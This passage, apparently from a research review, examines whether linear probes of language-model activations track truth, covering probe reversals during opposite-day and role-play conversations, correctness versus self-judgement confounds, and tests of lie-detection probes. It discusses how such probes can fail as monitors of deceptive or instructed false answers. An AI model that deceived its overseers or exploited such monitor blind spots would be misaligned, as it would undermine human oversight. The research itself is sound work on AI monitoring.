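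Another proposed repair, from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), is to group the contrast pairs by their prominent features and normalise each group separately. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried this on school mathematics problems with two proposed solutions and a remark that a professor favoured one of them, and found no appreciable improvement. The professor's choice was right half the time, and mentioning it lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Changing the punctuation or tense of one solution had much less effect, presumably because those features are less prominent to the model.

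They also used real political statements with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions. A probe fitted with true/false labels on simple number comparisons also failed, so some labelled data from an easier task did not solve the problem either.

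*OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting made-up content in model outputs, still includes CCS among its methods and uses the training labels to choose the sign. Where such labels exist, a researcher can at least measure how well the probe classifies the labelled examples. Canavan and colleagues worry about the tasks these methods were invented for, such as spotting illegal acts by an AI system that people would overlook. No one has reliable labels for those tasks, so a probe that tracked a property other than truth could go unnoticed until it failed badly.

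## Factuality and ethics scores that reverse during a conversation

In the secret-bit game, a reward or an instruction led the model to answer rivals falsely. A model's answers can also change over a conversation without either. For example, it may deny being conscious at the start and claim to be conscious by the end. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that factuality scores for the topic under discussion reversed in such conversations, even with a probe the team had refitted to withstand an instruction to answer falsely.

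### Balanced questions and a margin score

The researchers had a language model write yes/no questions on a topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. They removed ambiguous questions and balanced the "Yes" and "No" answers by hand, so a probe that only detects the word "Yes" has no advantage.

The researchers fitted their factuality probes only on generic questions, which cover basic science and the model's identity ("Are you a large language model?"). Conversation-relevant questions concern the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

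Most of the experiments use Gemma 3 27B. For every question, the researchers recorded the activation at the answer token for both "Yes" and "No". They fitted a logistic regression at each layer on 90% of the generic questions and kept the other 10% for testing.

To follow a direction through a conversation, they calculated a margin:

margin = Σ_q [ s(q, a⁺) − s(q, a⁻) ]

Here, s is the probe's linear score, a⁺ is the factual answer to question q, and a⁻ is the non-factual answer. The table below shows the sum calculated with invented scores for three questions.

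| Question | Factual / non-factual score at the start | Difference | Factual / non-factual score at the end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 / −1.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 / 1.0 | −2.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 / −1.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 / 1.0 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 / 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Margin | | 5.0 | | −2.5 |

The margin falls from 5.0 to −2.5, but the third question has the right order only at the end. A negative margin therefore describes the set as a whole, not necessarily each question. The margin is a sum, so it also grows with the number of questions, and its size means little when comparing sets of different lengths. Like the AUROC, it doesn't change if all scores rise or fall by the same amount.

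### Opposite day

The researchers first tested a short prompt in which they had written both the user's and the model's turns by hand. The user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of the real answer to every question. The scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. In the two examples that follow, the model says that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

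A probe fitted with no prompt before the question cleanly separated factual from non-factual answers to held-out questions in the same context. The separation shrank substantially after the opposite-day instruction. After the two examples, it had reversed, so non-factual answers scored as more "factual" than factual ones.

The researchers fitted an "ethics" direction on yes/no ethics questions in an empty context, and its margin also turned negative during the opposite-day conversation. If the direction represented a task-independent judgement of right and wrong, a game about inverted replies should not have reversed the margin's sign.

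Lampinen and colleagues suggest that both directions may follow the behaviour the model treats as correct. Training normally encourages factual and ethical answers, so correct behaviour is also factual and ethical unless the model is prompted to behave differently. The model's accuracy on general factual questions fits this explanation. It was 99.0% in an empty context and 11.8% on opposite day, so the model mostly followed the prompt. This corresponds to the case in the two-coordinate toy model where the prescribed answer is the stronger property.

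The reversal is strong evidence against calling the original direction "factuality", but it does not show what the direction measures instead. The questions that the model still answered truthfully could help show whether the direction tracks the prescribed answer or the one the model gives, but the paper does not report their scores separately. Its accuracy table also leaves out the ethics questions, so it is unclear how often the model's ethical answers reversed along with the probe scores.

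### A probe that withstands opposite day

The obvious repair is to add conflict cases to the probe's training data. The researchers refitted the factuality probe on generic questions, both in an empty context and with the opposite-day prompt, and labelled every answer by whether it was factually correct. Factual answers then scored higher than non-factual ones along the new direction in both conditions. The researchers did not report a similar repair for the ethics direction, so the remaining results concern only factuality.

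They then tested the refitted probe on two longer conversations. One was part of a dialogue about a model's consciousness that Shanahan and Singler had published in 2024. The other was a role-play, written by a language model, in which the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras (energy centres in the body, according to some Indian traditions) and eventually calls itself a god. The researchers replayed each conversation as though Gemma had written the assistant's messages, changing the assistant's name to match, and asked their questions at different points.

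In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, while the margin for questions about the topic turned negative. The accuracy of the model's answers to each set of questions changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Empty context | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
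| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The contrast between topics rules out two simple explanations. If the long transcript had merely degraded the probe, the scores for general facts should have worsened too. The model also had not switched to answering everything falsely, since it still got 95% of the general facts right. Its accuracy on identity questions did fall in the chakras conversation, where the assistant had just called itself a god.

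The stability of the generic scores is slightly less impressive than it looks, because the researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe classified generic questions in the target conversations. This favoured layers where those scores remained stable. They did not use the conversation-relevant questions to choose the layer, so the selection cannot explain why the scores on those questions reversed.

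Adding the opposite-day examples made little difference. The researchers saw similar reversals in both conversations when they repeated the analysis with the original probe, which was fitted only in an empty context. The added examples fixed the problem on the opposite-day prompt, but not in a conversation that led the model to false answers in another way.

During the consciousness conversation, the factual and non-factual answers swapped order, and all of them also drifted towards the "non-factual" side. This drift shows in their separate scores but not in the margin between them. A monitor with a fixed threshold could therefore rank the answers in the wrong order and flag too many of them.

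The chakras conversation provides better evidence that the scores moved away from the facts than the conversation about the model's own experiences. To calculate a margin for "Do you experience qualia?", Lampinen and colleagues have to decide which answer is factual, and they choose the model's denial. But whether language models have experiences is disputed, and a model's usual denial may partly result from how its developers trained it. The reversal on these questions therefore shows a departure from the model's default answer, which may or may not be true. The researchers included the chakras conversation because its answers should be less ambiguous.

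### What about the conversation matters

A replayed script might affect a model differently from a real conversation. To check this, the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's messages with only the changes that Gemma's replies required. The scores reversed much as they had in the replay, so the effect does not depend on using another model's replies, at least for this topic.

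In another test, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one for and one against. After a few turns, the factuality scores begin to swing back and forth depending on which side Gemma is playing. A lasting change in what the model "believed" would not produce such swings. Lampinen and colleagues take the swings as a sign that the scores adapt to the role. But the role and the latest message change together in this script, so a probe that responded to the transcript's most recent claim would presumably swing too.

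An abrupt change in the chakras conversation also partly undid the reversal. The researchers added a final exchange in which the user tells the model that it has been undergoing an evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticises what it said earlier. This moved the margin on chakra questions substantially back towards the correct answers, though not above zero. Unexpectedly, it also reduced the margin on generic questions, while the model's accuracy on those remained high at 94.8%. The probe's margin can therefore shrink without a matching drop in the model's accuracy.

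Fiction had a much weaker effect than the other conversations. The researchers wrote two conversations in which the user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. A story about a civilisation living inside the sun barely changed the scores for questions about it. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, had a somewhat larger effect. False content in the assistant's messages is therefore not enough to reverse the scores. It may matter whether the assistant presents the content as its own view or as a story. This explanation is plausible but not established, because there were only two stories and they also differed from the other conversations in length and subject.

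### What the refitted probe could be tracking

The toy model can show how a repaired probe might fail in this way. Add a third coordinate for the view v that goes with the role the model is playing, again coded +1 for yes and −1 for no:

x = (αt, βa, δv)

As before, t is the true answer and a is the prescribed one, while δ is the strength of the new property. Someone who plays the opposite-day game still knows that the sun is larger than the Earth, and says otherwise only because of the rules. It is therefore reasonable to set v = t on opposite day as well as in an empty context. With equal numbers of the two kinds of example, the prescribed answer cancels out as it did in the earlier remedy, and the difference of means is (2α, 0, 2δ). The resulting score is proportional to

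α²t + δ²v

The opposite-day examples remove the prescribed answer from the score, but they cannot remove the role's view, because that view matched the truth in every fitting example. With α = 1 and δ = 1.5, the scores are as follows.

| Question and context | View of the role | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Generic question, empty context | t | 3.25t |
| Generic question, opposite day | t | 3.25t |
| Generic question, chakras conversation | t | 3.25t |
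| Chakras question, chakras conversation | −t | −1.25t |

This reproduces the main pattern, in which scores reverse for conversation-relevant questions but not for generic ones, even though the first coordinate doesn't change and still contains the truth. But the example only shows that another case of aliasing could produce the pattern. Nobody has shown that Gemma has a separate coordinate for its role's view, and whether role-play changes what a model believes is a separate question.

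Another explanation is that the direction changes meaning because the model reorganises how it represents these topics during the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues describe their results as such a reorganisation. They write in their abstract that information "represented as factual" at the start can be "represented as non-factual" at the end, which suggests that the direction still means factuality and the model has moved the statements along it. But they warn in their discussion that a direction that correlates with a concept in some contexts may not keep that meaning in others. A frozen probe's scores fit either description.

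Researchers could fit a new probe on questions about chakras inside such conversations, again labelled by the facts, and test it on held-out questions. If it succeeded, the factual answer would still be linearly recoverable even though the frozen probe ranks it backwards. Comparing the two probes' directions would show how far the fitted direction had moved, although aliasing could also affect the new fit.

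*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) made this comparison with probes that detect whether a question lacks information needed to answer it. In three of four models, a probe fitted on single questions had AUROCs of 0.20 to 0.55 when applied to the successive turns of a conversation. Probes fitted on those turns reached 0.925 to 0.935, and their directions lay 57 to 81 degrees from the single-question directions. The information was therefore still available where the single-question probe failed.

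However, the refitted probes in that study may have succeeded partly by using surface features. A simple classifier based only on which words the users had written scored 0.91 on the same task. Comparing conversations only at the same turn removed length as a cue, and the classifier still scored 0.79, about the same as the probes under that restriction. A high score from a refitted probe on chakra questions would need a similar check before it could count as evidence that the model still represents the truth.

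Another limit is that Lampinen and colleagues take their activations after the answer. The activations may therefore reflect how the answer fits with the preceding text as well as whether it is true. They also cannot show whether the direction helped to produce the answer. The paper's steering experiments do not settle this, because they use a different direction, fitted just before the answer. Lampinen and colleagues also note that asking the question may itself alter the role the model is playing.

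### Other models, layers and methods

The effect is weaker in smaller versions of Gemma 3. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the scores still reversed by the end of both conversations, though somewhat less strongly. In the 4-billion-parameter model, scores on the conversation-relevant questions showed little reliable change. Larger models may adapt their representations more readily to a conversation, or the smallest model may be worse at using a long text. The comparison cannot separate these explanations, and three models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

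The researchers also tested Qwen3 14B, an open model from Alibaba. Its "factuality" and "ethics" scores both reversed on opposite day, with more noise than in Gemma. The researchers could not run the longer conversations on Qwen because, in an empty context, it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions as they had labelled them, where guessing would give 50%. This meant there was no clear starting order that could reverse. The opposite-day result therefore holds in two model families, while the result for the refitted probe comes only from Gemma 3.

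Choosing another layer does not remove the reversals. In Gemma 3 27B, factuality becomes reliably decodable around layers 24 to 26, and at the end of the conversations the reversals already appear at those layers. They remain fairly consistent through the later layers, particularly when the topic is chakras. In the secret-bit game, by contrast, the probes that reversed at the final layer had ranked the deceptive trials correctly at some earlier layer. However, the two experiments use activations from different tokens, so this difference may not come from the kind of deception or role-play.

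Unsupervised probes did worse than the labelled ones. The researchers ran CCS, the method based on logical consistency, 100 times from different starting points at the middle layer of Gemma. They kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly in an empty context. On questions about consciousness and chakras, these probes were usually better than chance before the conversation and often at or below chance after it. Unlike the labelled probes, many also fell below chance on generic questions after a conversation. A probe that satisfies logical consistency in one context may therefore fail in another, even on questions unrelated to the conversation.

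### Related results since

The published evidence for reversals in long conversations still comes from only a few scripts. Lampinen and colleagues tested so few because each script needs its own set of questions. Several other studies from 2026 are relevant to their findings, but they used different prompts, so none is a direct replication.

*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) measured how added text changes a "truth vector" in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, the researchers instructed the model either to support it or to refute it, and recorded the activation just before the reply. They subtracted the activation for the false reply from the activation for the true reply. They did this with and without a passage of relevant text, and measured the angle between the two resulting vectors. The angle was close to 90 degrees in early layers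 and much smaller in middle layers. It was consistently larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training than when the passage agreed with it.

These angles show that context matters, but they are less informative about truth than the name suggests. For a true statement, the vector points from "refute" to "support", and for a false one it points the other way. Since a statement has the same truth value with and without the passage, swapping all the truth labels would reverse both vectors in a pair and leave the angle between them unchanged. Adarsh and colleagues have therefore measured how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, but not whether the part of that difference that represents truth also changes.

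Other results suggest that role-play does not always reverse a truth probe's scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that prompts that made a model speak as a historical figure barely changed its probe scores, though the researchers placed the statements being scored in the user's message rather than the model's reply.

Von Klinski and colleagues provide the closest comparison, using the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model and a similar repair. They fitted a probe on plain true and false statements, negated statements, and questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, and labelled everything by the facts. Then they asked the model questions while it played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. When the true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, the probe still distinguished them well, with an average AUROC of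 0.900.

This seems to conflict with the reversals in the chakras conversation, but the experiments differ in ways that could matter. Von Klinski and colleagues gave each character a short system prompt and asked one question, whereas the chakras role-play develops over many messages. Their model answers in a full sentence, and they take the activation at the marker that ends the reply, not at the word "Yes" or "No". They kept only questions that the model answers correctly as an ordinary assistant, while Gemma got 77.8% of the chakra questions right before the conversation began. They leave gradual drift over a conversation to future work. Running their probe on the longer conversations would show whether its training data and token position are enough to prevent a reversal.

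## Correct answers and answers the model judges correct

Language models also give false answers by mistake, when no instruction or role calls for them. A model may still say that its wrong answer was correct when asked afterwards. A probe fitted on correct and incorrect answers could therefore be detecting whether an answer matches the facts or whether the model would call it correct if asked. The two usually go together in ordinary data. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated them by collecting both confident mistakes and correct answers that the model confidently rejected.

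### Four kinds of answer

Lu used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two kinds of question: maths problems, and questions about which actor played a character in a film. Each model answered every question eight times, with random sampling so that its answers varied. Lu kept the questions that had at least one correct and one wrong answer, and picked one of each at random. In a separate turn, Lu asked the model, "Do you believe the answer above is correct?" and calculated a self-judgement score from the probabilities of the two possible replies:

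p = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

An answer counts as endorsed if p is at least 0.7 and as rejected if p is at most 0.3. If either answer in a pair fell between these limits, Lu dropped the pair. This gives four groups, or cells.

| | Endorsed by the model | Rejected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

In Lu's example, a model answers that 14 × 14 is 197 (it is 196) and then judges this correct with p = 0.86, which puts the answer in cell C. The conflict cases are the correct but rejected answers in cell B and the wrong but endorsed answers in cell C. A probe for correctness should score the answers in B higher than those in C, and a probe for self-judgement should do the reverse.

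The confidence filter matters because apparent conflicts often involve uncertainty. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared truth probes with the outputs of two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. The probes and outputs often disagreed, but usually because one of the two had low confidence. Disagreements in which both were confident were common on only one of three datasets.

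Lu took each activation at the last token of the answer, before the question asking the model whether the answer was correct, so the probe could not read the "Yes" or "No" from the text.

In the filtered data, the models often misjudged whether their own answers were correct. Qwen2.5-7B judged 93% of its correct maths answers to be correct, but also 75% of its wrong ones, and Llama-3.1-8B judged two-thirds of its correct film answers to be wrong. Lu's counts imply that a probe reproducing these yes/no judgements perfectly would have an AUROC for correctness of only 0.55 to 0.75, depending on the model and subject.

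### Splitting the contrast in two

Write μ_A for the average activation in cell A, and likewise for the other cells. A typical set of fitting examples consists mostly of correct answers that the model endorses and wrong answers that it rejects. The difference of means then comes close to the mixed contrast

W_mix = μ_A − μ_D

in which correctness and self-judgement change together. With all four cells, Lu could split it into two parts:

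W_judge = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

W_correct = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

The self-judgement part, W_judge, compares endorsed with rejected answers of equal correctness. The correctness part, W_correct, compares correct with wrong answers that the model judges the same way. Adding the two cancels μ_B and μ_C and gives exactly W_mix.

To work out what each direction should do on the conflict cases, Lu assumed that correctness adds ±αv to an activation and self-judgement adds ±βu, where v and u are directions and α and β their strengths. (Lu's version also has an interaction term, which cancels here.) Under W_mix, the average score of wrong but endorsed answers minus that of correct but rejected ones is

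4β²‖u‖² − 4α²‖v‖²

so the stronger property decides the order, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

Under the same assumptions W_correct equals 2αv, which looks like a pure correctness direction. However, v and u need not be at right angles. The average W_correct score of correct but rejected answers minus that of wrong but endorsed ones is

4α²‖v‖² − 4αβ(u·v)

If the two directions overlap enough, this is negative, and even the correctness part ranks the conflict cases by self-judgement.

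### Transfer between maths and films

Lu fitted the directions on one subject, froze them and tested them on conflict cases from the other. Lu also fitted an ordinary difference of means between correct and wrong answers, without using the self-judgement labels. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth.

| Model | Fitted on → tested on | Correctness-only contrast: wrong but endorsed ranked higher | Self-judgement part: AUROC for self-judgement | Correctness part: AUROC for correctness |
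|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths → films | 0.722 | 0.750 | 0.300 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Films → maths | 0.653 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths → films | 0.794 | 0.823 | 0.222 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Films → maths | 0.567 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Maths → films | 0.721 | 0.708 | 0.286 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Films → maths | 0.788 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Maths → films | 0.874 | 0.928 | 0.167 |
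| OLMo-3-7B | Films → maths | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The correctness-only contrast ranked wrong but endorsed answers above correct but rejected ones in all eight tests, with AUROCs of 0.567 to 0.874. The contrast fitted on Qwen2.5-7B's maths answers still followed self-judgement on the film questions, even though the correctness and self-judgement labels agreed on only 59% of those maths answers. Question difficulty cannot explain the result, because every question contributed one correct and one wrong answer.

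The self-judgement part stayed above chance across subjects, with AUROCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness part scored 0.167 to 0.441, always below chance. The two labels are opposites here, as on the rival trials of the secret-bit game, so an AUROC of 0.167 for correctness means 0.833 for self-judgement. The direction Lu constructed to hold self-judgement constant therefore still ranked answers by it.

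One possible reason is that a yes/no label doesn't record how strongly the model endorses an answer. Among the answers it endorses, the model may endorse the correct ones more strongly. Comparing correct and wrong answers within that group would then measure strength of endorsement as well as correctness. Lu does not test this explanation.

The correctness part contains some information about correctness despite its below-chance scores. In a regression on all four cells that compared answers to the same question, the transferred scores rose with both correctness (weights of 0.098 to 0.226) and self-judgement (0.347 to 0.685). Because self-judgement has the larger weight, it determines the direction of the score when the two conflict. In six of the eight transfers, the self-judgement part had a larger correctness weight than the correctness part did, so the two parts differ less than their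 names suggest.

Changing the subject was not the main cause of the failure. When Lu fitted and tested on different questions from the same subject, the self-judgement part scored 0.649 to 0.915, while the correctness part scored below 0.5 in seven of eight cases, though some of these were close to chance. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on maths, where the correctness part scored 0.693 and the self-judgement part 0.652. There, the correctness part did pick out correct answers that the model had rejected. But when fitted on Llama's maths answers and tested on films, it scored only 0.222, so it was not a general direction for correctness.

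### Other explanations for the result

Endorsed answers might differ from other answers only in length or in their probability under the model. Lu removed the parts of the probe scores that answer probability and length could predict, then recalculated the gap between the last two columns of the table. The gap stayed positive in all eight transfers, ranging from 0.180 to 0.751, and was larger than the gaps from random directions and from directions fitted on shuffled labels.

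Lu then applied the frozen directions to TruthfulQA and to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Lu inserted each answer letter as the model's reply, rather than letting the model choose, and asked the model to judge it. Across all 16 combinations of model, fitting subject and test, the self-judgement part scored above 0.5 (0.544 to 0.823) and the correctness part scored below 0.5 (0.206 to 0.487). After Lu controlled for answer probability, length and letter, the gap between the two parts disappeared in one combination, OLMo-3-7B fitted on films and tested on TruthfulQA.

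The self-judgement part might also reflect a general readiness to say "Yes". To check this, Lu repeated the multiple-choice tests with X and Y in place of "Yes" and "No", and swapped the meanings of the two letters. All 16 gaps remained positive, though four were too uncertain to rule out zero. Those four came from MMLU sets that contained only 4 or 13 correct answers that the model rejected.

Lu filtered the conflict cases heavily, so they do not show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. For OLMo-3-7B, only 362 of 5,549 maths questions passed the filters. If a model judges most of its answers correctly, a probe for self-judgement could still have a high AUROC for correctness overall. The four models are also small, and all the directions are differences of means. Lu did not test whether a nonlinear probe, or one adapted to each task, could recover correctness from the same activations.

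### Mistakes that look like correct recall

Some confident mistakes may be hard to detect because the model produces them in the same way as correct answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association can lead a model to say correctly that Obama studied in Chicago, but also wrongly that he was born there.

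Cheang and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to complete 12,293 factual sentences. To classify each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", because the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. They called the remaining errors "unassociated". A typical unassociated error would be an invented birthplace for an unknown person.

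They then fitted separate probes to distinguish each type of error from correct answers. For Llama-3-8B, the probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors, but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. In the secret-bit game, including conflict cases in the fitting data restored an AUROC of 1.000, but here even probes fitted directly on the associated errors did poorly. Better labels can't help much if the activations contain little information about whether the answer is true.

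Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because they are defined as errors that rely on the subject at least as much as a typical correct answer does. But Cheang and colleagues also found similarities in measurements they had not used for the classification, such as the size of the subject's activations. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, they claimed that language models do not encode truthfulness at all. In the later version, they say that internal states "mainly" reflect recall, which fits the evidence better because the probes scored somewhat above chance on associated errors.

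Strong recall could explain why a model endorses a wrong answer, which would link these errors to Lu's cell C. Neither study tested this, because Cheang and colleagues did not ask the models to judge their own answers and Lu did not measure recall.

### A frozen probe and the answer the model keeps

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a correctness probe on a model's first answers to trivia questions, then applied it without refitting it after the user had replied. When the user only asked the model to answer again, Qwen2.5-7B was wrong both times in 81 cases, and in these the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.38 on average. The estimate rose by 0.64 when the user supplied the correct answer and the model adopted it. Tran concludes that in this model the probe tracks "answer persistence" rather than truth.

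The first of these figures is partly an artefact. Tran had fitted the probe on first answers to the same questions, and it separated right from wrong answers perfectly, so the wrong answers' scores started near 0 and could hardly fall. When Tran tested the probe only on questions left out of the fitting, the rise in Qwen2.5-7B was still 0.32. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise of 0.20, but the result did not replicate in the other four models. Tran ran this check after seeing the main results, and the study includes no steering experiments.

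"Persistence" also fits only some of the results. The score rose when the model replaced a wrong answer with the user's correct one, which should not happen if it measured whether the model keeps its first answer. It fell by 0.35 when the user talked the model out of a correct answer. A measure of truth would also rise in the first case and fall in the second. Only the rise for repeated wrong answers is clear evidence that the score does not measure truth.

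The probe also doesn't seem to track self-judgement in Lu's sense. Tran asked the model whether its current answer was true and recorded the probability it gave. For the repeated wrong answers, this probability rose by only 0.012. After the user had argued for a wrong answer, the probability still ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.862, while the probe's AUROC on held-out questions had fallen from 0.848 to 0.649. Keeping an answer and judging it correct are therefore different properties, and a correctness probe might track either one.

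### Commitment and confidence as separate directions

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found similar evidence in Gemma 4 31B, a larger model than Lu's. The model answered multiple-choice questions and later decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". At the position just after the answer, before the model had seen the second prompt, a linear probe predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

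But the two probes' directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of −0.01, so fitting a probe on correctness in this model did not simply produce the commitment direction. The correctness probe's scores could still follow commitment, because scores along perpendicular directions can be correlated. Lu's test on conflict cases would show whether the scores follow commitment.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, also found separate directions. One probe predicted how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another predicted the confidence the model stated in words. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04, so a signal that predicts accuracy is not always the same as stated confidence. However, Miao and Ungar took activations before the model answered, so their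 accuracy probe measures how likely the model is to get a question right. That likelihood cannot distinguish the right and wrong answers Lu compared, because both were answers to the same question.

### Could a model encode anything better than its own judgement?

A defender of correctness probes could reply that these tests set an impossible standard. An activation depends only on the model's weights and the text it has read, not on the facts that make an answer correct. A model without outside access can therefore encode at most its own estimate of correctness. If the model is confidently wrong, a good measure of that estimate should score the wrong answer highly. On this view, Lu's results show that the probe validly measures belief and that researchers had mislabelled it as a measure of truth. Kumaran makes the related point that confidence can be a genuine estimate of correctness even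 if it tracks correctness badly.

The reply is right that nobody should expect a probe to correct a false belief when nothing in the model or the prompt contradicts it. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence that a model has little private information about its own accuracy. They predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model that had read the same question. The model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, but no advantage on maths problems.

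A model could encode a better estimate of correctness than its yes/no judgement. In the film questions, the probability each model had assigned to its answer tended to be higher for correct answers it rejected than for wrong answers it endorsed (AUROC 0.546 to 0.692), so the probabilities contained information about correctness that the judgements did not reflect. In maths, the probabilities tended to be higher for the wrong answers, but a probe on Llama's activations favoured correct answers that the model had rejected. Kumaran also found that, in models that answer without step-by-step reasoning, answer probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

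Calling the probe a measure of belief would also need more evidence than a single yes/no reply. Lu points out that the model's judgement may reflect familiarity, fluency or a habit of standing by its answers. What else a belief would require is a separate question, which role-play makes pressing. Labelling the probe "the model will judge this answer correct" is a weaker claim, and Lu's transfer tests directly support it.

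The probe's uses depend on whether it follows correctness or the model's own judgement of its answers. A probe that follows self-judgement will miss confident mistakes, which are the errors a user most needs help noticing. It might be more useful for detecting lies, because a model that lies gives an answer it would not endorse if asked honestly. But Lu's models had no reason to lie, so the experiments do not show whether the scores would still follow a model's honest judgement when it has a reason to lie.

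## Instruction compliance, likelihood and user expectations

When a model gives a false answer on purpose, that answer usually also follows its instructions and is likely, so a probe that scores it as true could be tracking instruction compliance or likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues tested such explanations separately, using datasets in which one of these other properties always has the opposite value to truth. A probe that tracks that property perfectly therefore has an AUROC of 0 at classifying truth.

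### Three tests that set a rival against truth

The likelihood test is a quiz in which wrong answers earn a point and right answers earn nothing. In the published example, the prompt shows 16 earlier rounds, 14 of them answered wrongly, followed by the question "Is 11 a prime number?" The researchers score both "Yes" and "No" as the model's reply. After so many wrong answers, the model gives the false reply the higher probability in every pair. However, the prompt includes the correct answer to each question, so a probe could pass this test by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt.

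In the persona-belief test, the system prompt tells the model to play Nora, who privately believes that 7 times 6 is 13. The prompt also allows the reply to agree or disagree with Nora's view. The researchers score the replies "42" and "13", each in the same short sentence. Neither reply breaks an instruction, so a low AUROC here is hard to attribute to instruction compliance.

The compliance test uses the bracket rule from the opening section. The prompt requires the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the researchers score the replies "(13)" and "[11]". Other examples require round brackets, so bracket shape does not reveal the label. The true sum always breaks the rule and the false sum always follows it, although the prompt never requires a wrong sum.

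A reply in the wrong format is probably also less likely, so the compliance test alone does not separate compliance from likelihood. But a probe that passes the likelihood test and fails the compliance test cannot simply be tracking likelihood.

### What earlier researchers fitted their probes on

Von Klinski and colleagues applied the tests to eight linear probes from earlier work, which they named after the researchers who designed them. The probes differ mainly in the data used to fit them.

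The Marks/Bürger probe is built from true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations. The "Truth" version uses the activation at the last token of the bare statement. Von Klinski and colleagues adapted this into a "Lie" version, in which the same statement is the model's reply to a request for a fact and the activation comes from the marker that ends the reply.

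Several probes contrast honest and dishonest behaviour:

- Zou RepE and Goldowsky-Dill RepE use the same true statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be untruthful or dishonest.
- Goldowsky-Dill Roleplay uses scenes in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.
- Cooney DYL ("Did You Lie") uses honest and deceptive answers about the locations of cities. A follow-up question asks, "Did you lie?", and the probe takes the activation at the "Yes" or "No".
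- Cundy DolusChat uses 129,776 replies that either repeat or contradict information in the system prompt.

The remaining two probes each come from a single question. MacDiarmid CP ("contrast pair") is the difference between the activations for "yes" and "no" after "Are you a helpful AI?" Goldowsky-Dill SD ("self-description") is the same difference after "Are you being deceptive?"

### False answers given in character

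To test the probes on falsehoods that models produce themselves, von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B to 1,486 questions. Each model answered every question once as an ordinary assistant and once in character. The 15 characters include a flat-earther, a *Star Trek* citizen and an astronomer who follows Ptolemy. The system prompts describe the character without dictating its answers. For example, the assistant answers yes to "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" and the astronomer answers no.

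If researchers score each answer only under the prompt that produced it, every true answer follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a persona prompt. A probe that detects the persona rather than truth would then have a perfect AUROC. To remove this shortcut, von Klinski and colleagues also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. There, the true answer is out of character and should be less likely than the false answer, which the model generated under that prompt.

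"True" here means consistent with the model's default belief, which matches the facts on these questions. Whether a probe should follow that standard during role-play is a separate question. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Likelihood test | Persona-belief test | Compliance test | Persona data, original prompts | Persona data, same persona prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
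| Marks/Bürger Truth | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 | 0.628 | 0.607 |
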